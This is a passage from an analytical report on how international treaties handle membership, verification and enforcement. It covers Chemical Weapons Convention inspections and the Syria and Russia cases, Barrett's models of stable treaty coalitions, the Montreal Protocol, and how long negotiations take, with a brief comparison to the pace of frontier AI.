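The 200 industry inspections that year took place in 39 countries. More than 4,000 plants in the unlisted group are open to inspection, so a typical one can expect a visit about once in thirty years. That may still deter a company with a lot to lose, but a routine visit is unlikely to uncover a hidden programme. Inspectors go to sites that governments have declared, and a government making weapons would presumably do it somewhere else.

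OPCW (2025) set a budget of 82.9 million euros for 2026, including 33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Funding these inspections is a recurring problem. Thirty-two parties were in arrears when the Conference adopted the budget. Late payments, some from major contributors, had forced the Secretariat to use up its entire cash reserve in October 2025. Arias warned the following March that rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the Secretariat from completing the 2026 plan.

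### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections would miss undeclared sites, so the convention also provides for challenge inspections, which any party can request at any place in another party's territory. Suppose country A suspects that country B is making nerve agent at an army depot. A sends the Executive Council and the Director-General a request that names the site and sets out its evidence. B has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither A nor B takes part in the decision. The high threshold makes an inspection hard to block.

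B is better placed to delay an inspection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site, and can keep them outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. In the meantime it must record the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can check traffic at the exits once they reach the perimeter. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours to inspect.

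B can also limit what the inspectors see, under rules known as managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals. It may ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If B withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Without this compromise, governments would probably not have opened military bases that hold unrelated secrets. Some proposals for inspecting AI data centres borrow the idea.

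Other rules keep what inspectors learn confidential. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a Confidentiality Commission settles disputes about leaks. In OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the Deputy Director-General describes the aim as disclosing enough to show compliance while protecting governments' legitimate secrets. The rules also matter to companies, because a competitor could learn a lot from a plant's production records.

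No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because the accuser risks more than it can expect to gain. The accused state might remove the evidence over four days, and a clean report would then help to clear it. The accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and could face a challenge at one of its own bases in return. If the Council decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. The longer governments go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will look.

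Governments have used gentler methods than challenge inspections. The United States has raised suspicions privately with several parties. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan to respond to reports of chemical attacks in its civil war, and the countries have since exchanged letters through the Council. By March 2026 nobody had sent the Secretariat a sufficiently substantiated request to take further action, and Arias emphasised that it had no authority to act on its own. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to tell because nobody has tested the procedure on a real suspect.

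### Why states joined

The convention restricts trade with non-members, which hurts their chemical industries. Parties may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them. A buyer in a non-member state must provide a certificate of intended use to get Schedule 3 chemicals.

These rules helped persuade the United States to join. American chemical companies had taken part in trial inspections and helped to shape the industry rules, and they did not want to be left out of the convention. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, estimated that exclusion could cost them up to 600 million dollars a year in sales. President Clinton also had a deadline. Because 65 other states had ratified the convention, it would enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States missed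 that date, it would have no say in the OPCW's first decisions and no Americans among its inspectors. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two thirds it needed.

The senators attached 28 conditions to their approval of the convention. One bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Another preserves the use of riot control agents in some military situations, such as certain peacekeeping operations. In 1998, Congress passed a law that lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give. No President has used this power against a challenge inspection, because no country has requested one, but another government could cite the law to justify turning inspectors away.

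The trade limits probably mattered most to governments that had an export industry and no strong wish to keep chemical weapons. They did not persuade Egypt, Israel or North Korea, which have stayed out for security reasons. Egypt has linked joining to Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel signed in 1993 but has never ratified. The convention had 87 parties when it entered into force and now has 193, but most of the newcomers had no chemical weapons to give up.

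### Destroying the declared stockpiles

Eight parties declared stockpiles, which totalled 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student conferences. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria had the rest. Inspectors verified the destruction of all of it, and the United States destroyed its last chemical munition in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated an entire class of declared weapons under inspection on this scale.

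Russia and the United States took much longer to destroy their chemical weapons than the convention allowed. The deadline was April 2007, which could be extended to April 2012 but "in no case" beyond. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in 2023, partly because residents of Kentucky and Colorado opposed incinerators and Congress ordered the army to find other methods. Neither country was penalized. Instead, the Conference decided in 2011 to require regular reports and visits, with only Iran voting against. Few doubted that both countries meant to finish, and punishing them would have done little to speed up the work.

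Some of this destruction would have happened without the convention. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention went further by requiring members to destroy their entire stocks and sending inspectors to confirm it. Russia relied on American, German and other foreign money to build its destruction plants. The convention's effect is clearer for India, which had publicly denied having chemical weapons but declared more than 1,000 tonnes after it ratified.

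Declarations can also be incomplete. Libya declared its stockpile in 2004, and inspectors were overseeing its destruction when Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. The new government then found and declared mustard gas shells that Gaddafi had hidden. Older weapons are a separate problem. Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far.

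### Syria

Syria joined the Convention because of a military threat. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) attributes the decision to join to Russian and American pressure and the threat of strikes. Syria acceded on 14 September 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 had shipped them out for destruction. A UN Security Council resolution backed the plan and threatened measures if Syria did not comply.

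Syria's declaration was false. It listed 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. Syria also kept using chemical weapons. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, UN and OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine and sarin on opposition areas, which Syria and Russia denied.

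Russia protected Syria at the Security Council. It vetoed sanctions, together with China, in February 2017, and that November it blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team set up to identify the culprits. Western governments then turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own Secretariat identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The Secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team could not enter the country, so it worked from witness interviews, samples, videos and flight data.

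In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the facilities behind those attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, Oman Observer reported. No party had received this penalty before. In 2023 the Conference also recommended that parties restrict exports to Syria of chemicals and equipment that could help it make weapons.

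Governments acting outside the OPCW imposed the heavier penalties. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in April 2017. A year later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites after an attack in Douma. The convention does not authorise such strikes, and many lawyers considered them illegal. The United States and the EU also imposed sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists. Reported attacks became rare after 2018, but by then the Syrian government had recaptured most of the areas it had been gassing, so the strikes may not have been the reason.

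Losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to a Syrian government trying to win a civil war, which is the weakness Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe. Inspectors did deprive Syria of most of its nerve agent ingredients, and they kept an official record of the gaps in its declaration for more than a decade. But they couldn't complete the disarmament while Bashar al-Assad was in power.

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the identification team entered Syria for the first time two months later. But when inspectors reached a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, they learned that someone had taken them away a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria declared 42 of the bombs and destroyed them in August, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria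 destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The original terms required Syria to complete all the measures from 2020 first, and in late May the OPCW recorded that it had completed none of them. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had allowed the Council to act on "any progress made" instead. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that Qatar proposed the decision with 66 co-sponsors and the Council adopted it by consensus. The parties evidently preferred to reward a cooperative new government than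 to keep punishing the country for Assad's actions.

### Russia

The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

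Britain asked the Secretariat for technical help rather than requesting a challenge inspection in Russia. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification of the poison but did not say who had made it, which was outside their task. Governments imposed the penalties. More than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, the United States imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical weapons, and the EU sanctioned four intelligence officers. In 2019 the parties also agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists.

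Much the same happened in August 2020, when Navalny collapsed on a flight over Siberia. German doctors found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed it from samples its own team collected in Berlin. The EU and Britain sanctioned six Russian officials and a research institute. In October 2021, a group of 45 parties formally questioned Russia through the OPCW, and Russia responded mainly by asking questions in return.

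Ukraine has accused Russian troops of thousands of chemical attacks since the full-scale invasion of 2022, mostly with tear gas dropped by drones to drive soldiers out of their trenches. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples collected by Ukrainian investigators near the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. The OPCW did not identify who had used it, because Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemicals. The United States had already concluded in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions.

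Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine and has sent the OPCW about 40 notes about them in three years. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, said he hoped OPCW experts would visit Russia in 2027. Russia and the OPCW have been negotiating the terms since Russia requested a visit in July 2025.

No OPCW body has formally found Russia responsible for any of these attacks. The 2018 decision gave the Secretariat a standing task of identifying perpetrators only in Syria. Arias told the Council in March 2026 that extending this task to other countries would require a new decision for each case. Without a formal finding, the parties would struggle to justify a suspension like Syria's, and they have not voted on one.

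They have instead refused to elect Russia to the Executive Council, where it had sat since 1997. Russia lost its seat in November 2023 and has failed in every election since. In the latest vote, on 24 November 2026, Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, which cites Ukraine's foreign ministry. Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026) reported Tarabrin's complaint that states with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats. A bloc of that size could block the Council's substantive decisions, which need a two-thirds majority. Russia can still vote in the Conference and request a challenge inspection.

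## How do ratification breadth, verification and enforcement affect one another?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit members' factories, yet the treaty has about as many parties as the Paris Agreement, which requires governments only to submit pledges and reports. The table compares the four cases, with separate rows for Kyoto and Paris because they work so differently.

| Treaty | Parties | Key absentees | Depth | Verification | Penalty | Measured effect |
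|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural diversity convention | 161 | United States | Very low | Self-reporting every four years | None | Better statistics and a small fund; little sign that reluctant governments changed policy |
| Biodiversity convention | 196 | United States | Low, because "as far as possible" qualifies most duties | National reports | None | None of the 20 targets for 2020 fully met |
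| Kyoto Protocol | 192, of which 38 originally had targets | United States; Canada left in 2012 | High for a few countries, low overall | Expert review of emissions data | Smaller future allowance and loss of trading rights; nothing for outsiders | Domestic emissions about 7% lower in two studies, hardly lower in a third |
| Paris Agreement | 194 | United States, Iran | Each government decides | Reports with expert review | None | Forecast warming down from about 4°C to 2.8°C, largely for other reasons |
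| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | High for states with stockpiles | Inspectors | Loss of votes, possible referral to the Security Council; trade limits for outsiders | All 72,304 declared tonnes destroyed; Syria kept attacking with gas after joining |

The number of parties is a poor indicator of how strict a treaty is. The strictest treaty has 32 more parties than the cultural diversity convention, which requires almost nothing.

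The United States has joined the one treaty in the table that provides for inspections but none of the three without penalties, so strictness did not keep it away either. Kyoto's penalties applied only to members, so the United States avoided them by staying out and Canada by withdrawing. The chemical convention, however, limits trade with non-members, which worried American chemical companies. A state's decision to join may therefore depend more on what it would lose by staying out than on how closely the treaty would supervise it.

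Four hand-picked cases cannot prove this. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, so joining required less of the United States than an equally strict climate treaty would have. The four cases also leave out negotiations that collapsed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors, partly because it thought inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Adding this failed negotiation to the table would make strict verification look like a greater obstacle to agreement.

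### Why voluntary treaties tend to stay small

The economist Scott Barrett has developed a theory of how penalties and membership are connected. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so every state must find it worthwhile to join and to stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a version of the theory that needs only arithmetic.

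Suppose that cutting emissions costs a state 10 (say, billions of dollars a year) and gives every state in the world, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that cuts alone loses 7. The states do better by cutting together:

| States that cut | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 200 | 590 | no outsiders |

At least four states must act together for each of them to gain, because 10 divided by 3 is between 3 and 4. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then lose 1 each by continuing to cut. They would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2.

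A fifth state has no reason to join, because it already gets 12 for free. If it joined, it would get 15 in benefits and pay 10, which leaves 5. If a treaty began with five members, each would want to leave, since the other four would still gain from cutting without it. The same reasoning applies to any further state, so the stable group has four members however many states exist. With 200 states, those four achieve 2 per cent of what everybody could gain by cutting together.

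The members could try to solve this by agreeing to all stop cutting if anyone leaves. In a treaty with 200 members, though, stopping would leave each of the remaining 199 states 587 worse off, so they would surely renegotiate and carry on without the deserter. Barrett therefore counts a threat as credible only if the states that must carry it out would not prefer, as a group, to drop it. The threat passes this test with four members but fails with five.

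Barrett concludes that only a few states can sustain a treaty where cooperation would achieve most. If the benefit of each cut is small compared with its cost, the stable group can be very large, but there is little to gain. In one of his examples, a cut costs 149 and gives each state 1. All 150 states can sustain a treaty, but each ends up better off by just 1.

Barrett's model also bears on the argument between Chayes and Chayes, who think that states generally keep their promises, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who think that deep treaties need enforcement. The model assumes that every party does what it promised, but the stable group still has only four members, because no rule of international law obliges a state to join. So even if Chayes and Chayes are right about compliance, that doesn't solve the problem of states that stay out.

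### Penalties for outsiders and for cheats

Members can change the result by penalizing every state outside the treaty. Suppose all 200 states have joined and one considers leaving. It would save 10 and lose the 3 it gets from its own cut, for a net gain of 7. A penalty of at least 7 would cancel that gain and keep every state in.

A penalty of that size works only if governments would really impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a threat that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett considers this threat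 credible because the harm falls on the target, although tariffs also raise prices for buyers in the country that imposes them.

Kyoto's enforcement branch suspended Ukraine's right to trade emission allowances, even though Ukraine held a great many spare ones. Barrett had doubted that Kyoto's members would use this penalty, their most practical one, against a large seller, because the price would rise for the countries that needed to buy. The suspension may have been possible because so many other spare allowances were available that buyers hardly noticed.

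So far everybody can see who is cutting, but a state could join, secretly skip the cut and report that it had made it. It would gain the same 7 and face a penalty only if caught. The treaty deters secret cheating only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least 7. A penalty of 7 is enough if inspectors catch every cheat, but it must be 14 if they catch half and 70 if they catch 10 per cent.

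Better verification can therefore make up for weaker penalties, and heavier penalties for weaker verification, but only within limits. If the heaviest penalty that members would impose is 20, inspectors must catch at least 35 per cent of cheats. In the model, inspections that lead to no penalty deter nobody, however thorough they are. Hoffman and colleagues likewise found, on thin evidence, that oversight alone had no measurable benefit outside trade. Real governments may also fear embarrassment, which the model leaves out.

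A state's option to leave a treaty also limits how heavily the treaty can penalise it. Suppose that a treaty penalises cheats by 70 but outsiders by only 7. A state that is caught would rather leave and lose 7, so a 10 per cent chance of detection no longer deters it. Canada avoided its Kyoto penalty by leaving, although it had missed its target openly. A treaty with poor verification therefore needs a heavy penalty for leaving as well as for cheating.

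*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a similar product in a model of secret weapons programmes. A state that cheats can lose the rewards of a deal because monitors detect the programme early, or because the programme succeeds and the state wants its rivals to know about the new weapon. The second possibility makes punishment more likely, but the punishment comes after the balance of power has shifted.

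### What the model leaves out

Barrett's model assumes identical states that each either make the whole cut or do nothing. Every cut is worth 3, however many states have already cut. States care only about their own material gain, and none pays another to join. In the worked examples, states lose nothing by imposing penalties. Barrett notes that real countries differ. For example, a large economy might gain 12 from its own cut, and would then make it without a treaty.

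Karp (2018) surveys models that relax these assumptions by adding trade sanctions, social norms, payments between countries, or technologies that become cheaper as more countries adopt them. In models with repeated rounds, patient countries may stay in a large treaty because they expect it to shrink if they leave, but Karp warns that the reactions that hold such treaties together may be implausible. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that allowing two separate agreements instead of one does not overturn Barrett's result when many countries are involved.

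Domestic politics may help broaden participation in treaties. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model politicians who want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to spend while in office. These politicians have an extra reason to sign a treaty because it can bind their successors. In the model, this leads more countries to join, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The American record on the Paris Agreement gives this idea little support, since a successor needed only a year's notice to undo the commitment.

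The exact group of four therefore matters less than how a state weighs what it gains by staying out against what it loses, both of which a treaty can change.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 seems to contradict Barrett's pessimistic result. Its 198 parties include every UN member and the EU. It is also demanding, requiring rich and poor countries alike to phase out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer.

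Cass Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that CFCs and greenhouse gases both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no nation can solve ozone depletion or climate change alone. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty did better partly because its drafters dealt with the states that might stay out.

The Montreal Protocol bans trade between parties and non-parties in the chemicals themselves and in products that contain them, so a country outside the treaty could not sell members a refrigerator filled with CFCs. The drafters also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts judged this impractical. Barrett wrote in 2008 that the parties had never had to impose the trade ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would have helped members by stopping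 CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. This approach would be harder to copy in a climate treaty, since making almost any product involves some emissions.

The parties added payments to the trade threat in 1990, when they agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the costs that developing countries incur in switching to other chemicals. Rich countries had contributed 2.27 billion dollars by July 2007. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed on the fund, which suggests that the trade threat alone had not been enough for them. In the worked example, paying each member 4 would reduce the penalty that outsiders must face from 7 to 3.

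The substitutes may have mattered most. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for these as it ended the sale of CFCs. Barrett estimates that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. For those countries, the 3 in the example would be more than 10, so they had no reason to free-ride.

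Montreal is therefore weaker evidence for trade penalties than it first appears. It changed rich countries' behavior less than the size of their cuts suggests, because they would have made many of those cuts anyway. It required more of developing countries, which had less money to spare and in some cases were just beginning to make refrigerators in large numbers. Barrett still credits the treaty with a large effect of its own and says the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

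Verification under the Montreal Protocol is fairly light. Governments report their own production and trade, and no international inspectors visit their factories. But anybody with the right instruments can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Most treaties cannot count on evidence like this, which governments have no way to withhold.

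The Montreal Protocol's provisions also reinforced one another. Its cuts are permanent, so countries could not wait for them to expire, whereas Kyoto's first targets covered only five years. The protocol limits consumption as well as production, which makes it harder for a country to replace its own production with imports. By 1998 the parties had adjusted or amended it seven times. Many ozone-depleting chemicals also warm the climate, and Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the protocol had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was designed to.

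### Does breadth cost depth?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that treaties that start with a few committed members tend to become deeper than treaties that admit everybody at the start. For example, if eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, vote on a single limit, the sixth state gets its way because it is in the middle. If only the first five had formed the treaty, the third would have got its way, and the limit would have been stricter.

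Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on all states having the same limit. In his model, states negotiate a separate limit for each state. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2. If only the four make a treaty, they cut their combined emissions from 4 to about 1.5, while the fifth still emits 2. If all five take part, the four cut their combined emissions to about 0.8 and the fifth cuts to about 1.3, so total emissions are 2.2 instead of 3.5. Including the reluctant state makes the others willing to cut more because it cuts its own emissions in return.

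But Gilligan also assumes that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. Without this rule, the fifth state would do slightly better outside a treaty among the other four, because it would still benefit from their cuts. The same incentive keeps Barrett's group at four, so the two results are compatible. A reluctant member need not weaken the terms for everyone else, provided that something prevents it from free-riding.

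Separate limits for different states help explain how the Montreal Protocol could be both broad and deep. It entered into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world CFC consumption, and it gave developing countries easier limits at first. Some treaties cannot vary their terms in this way. States that share a currency must share a monetary policy, and Gilligan notes that European governments set strict conditions for entry before they adopted the euro. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same final limit of zero for every state, and the states that most want to keep the option of chemical weapons have stayed out.

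Gilligan also points to Kyoto as an agreement with different limits for different members, but it is an awkward example because the absence of limits for China was one of the US Senate's main objections. In the model, emissions cuts do not move business from one country to another. In real trade they can, so a generous limit for one state may give its competitor a reason to stay out.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), looked for a trade-off between depth and participation in 211 global environmental treaties. They recorded each treaty's provisions and how many states had ratified it by 2006. The table gives the estimated effect of each feature on ratification, allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

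| Treaty feature | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Precise targets seem to deter some governments from joining a treaty, while monitoring and enforcement do not. Financial or technical help attracts many more. The Montreal Protocol, which combined exact limits with a fund, is consistent with this. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to win members.

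The figures on enforcement deserve the least weight. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had enforcement provisions, and they concede that most of these may be nominal. A government has little reason to avoid a penalty it never expects to face. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. A count of ratifications treats every state alike, so a climate treaty that gained thirty small countries and lost the United States would look like a success.

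Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups find it harder to make a deep first trade agreement because their members want such different things, but they do not expect the same difficulty in follow-up agreements. Barrett (2002) argues in *Consensus Treaties* that countries will often do better with a treaty that all of them join, even though keeping everybody in means making it shallower.

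Treaties that would bind their members well may take longer to agree, a delay that can't be seen by counting ratifications. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that when governments expect to deal with one another for a long time, they can enforce an agreement more easily but also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they would have to live with a bad deal for longer.

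### When inspection reveals too much

States could in theory prevent secret cheating by allowing inspections so thorough that nobody could hide anything. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom do this, even though an inspected agreement would leave both sides richer than an arms race would, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help an enemy attack.

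A deal is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Whether such a level exists depends on what states are limiting and where they keep it. Verifying a ban on making nuclear explosive material means visiting a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning the material into bombs would mean visiting many military bases, because that work is small in scale and easy to disguise.

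Iraq is their starkest case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed access to presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam personally. At the time, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction of the inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

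Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work, so nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain refused these, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few weapons it had. Its navy minister wanted to hide the "bareness of the cupboard" from France, which was relying on British protection against Germany.

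Better technology or narrower inspections can sometimes make it possible to meet both requirements. Coe and Vaynman attribute the first American and Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, partly to satellites that could count missile silos from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

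Coe and Vaynman have good archival evidence that officials worried about exposure, but it is harder to show that this worry was decisive. The Soviet Union accepted inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, so the change in attitude to secrecy was only one of several changes at the time. Their model also implies that two states would always reach a deal if inspection revealed nothing beyond compliance, but real governments do not always agree so readily. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, although a network of seismic and other stations can detect most tests without anyone entering a weapons laboratory. Some senators doubted that the network would catch the smallest tests, and some wanted to keep the option of testing.

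States can also assign verification to a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a country is complying, but both sides have to trust it. American intelligence penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which gave Saddam good reason to fear them. Chemical weapons inspectors have stricter secrecy rules and mostly visit civilian factories, where there are fewer military secrets to find.

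## How do negotiators get from general principles to binding rules, and how long does it take?

Before a treaty can constrain anyone, diplomats have to agree on terms, such as how much inspectors may see, and governments then have to ratify it. This took eight to thirteen years in most of the four cases. The times in the table run from the start of talks to the first duty that outsiders could check, such as filing a report by a deadline or staying under an emissions limit.

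| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | In force | First measurable duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | Sept 1992 | April 1997 | Declare stockpiles, May 1997 | 29 years |
| Biodiversity convention | Nov 1988 | May 1992 | Dec 1993 | First national reports, Jan 1998 | 9 years |
| Cartagena Protocol | Nov 1995 | Jan 2000 | Sept 2003 | Notify importers of modified seed, Sept 2003 | 8 years |
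| Nagoya Protocol | Feb 2004 | Oct 2010 | Oct 2014 | Check users of genetic resources, Oct 2014 | 11 years |
| Climate convention | Dec 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | Rich countries' first emissions reports, Sept 1994 | 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | Emissions limits, from Jan 2008 | 13 years |
| Paris Agreement | Dec 2011 | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | New or updated pledges, 2020 | 9 years |
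| Cultural diversity convention | Oct 2003 | Oct 2005 | March 2007 | First four-yearly reports, 2012 | 8 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Diplomats first took up chemical weapons in 1968 but only began drafting a full treaty in 1984, and counting from then would cut the 29 years to 13. The climate convention, the one quick case, at first required little that anyone could check beyond a report.

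Treaties were delayed at different stages. The Kyoto Protocol waited seven years after adoption for enough ratifications to enter into force. The chemical weapons talks were slow before adoption, partly because the United States wanted to keep some of its stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined. President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand in May 1991, and the text was ready 16 months later. Drafting seldom causes the delay. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. They had been negotiating a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

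Frontier AI moves faster than most of these timetables. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Those eight months are shorter than any negotiation in the table, and shorter than the eleven months the Paris Agreement took to enter into force, which was unusually quick. If diplomats had met in March to write rules for any model that scored above 50 per cent, such models would have existed before they finished, although a puzzle test is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

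### Who can stop a text

Consensus gives every government some power to block decisions, and the climate talks still depend on it. The 1992 climate convention required the parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any state that wanted to keep its veto could block a move to majority voting. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed a draft rule that allowed majority voting as a last resort. In Berlin in 1995, the parties therefore agreed to apply all the draft rules except that one, and they have worked that way ever since.

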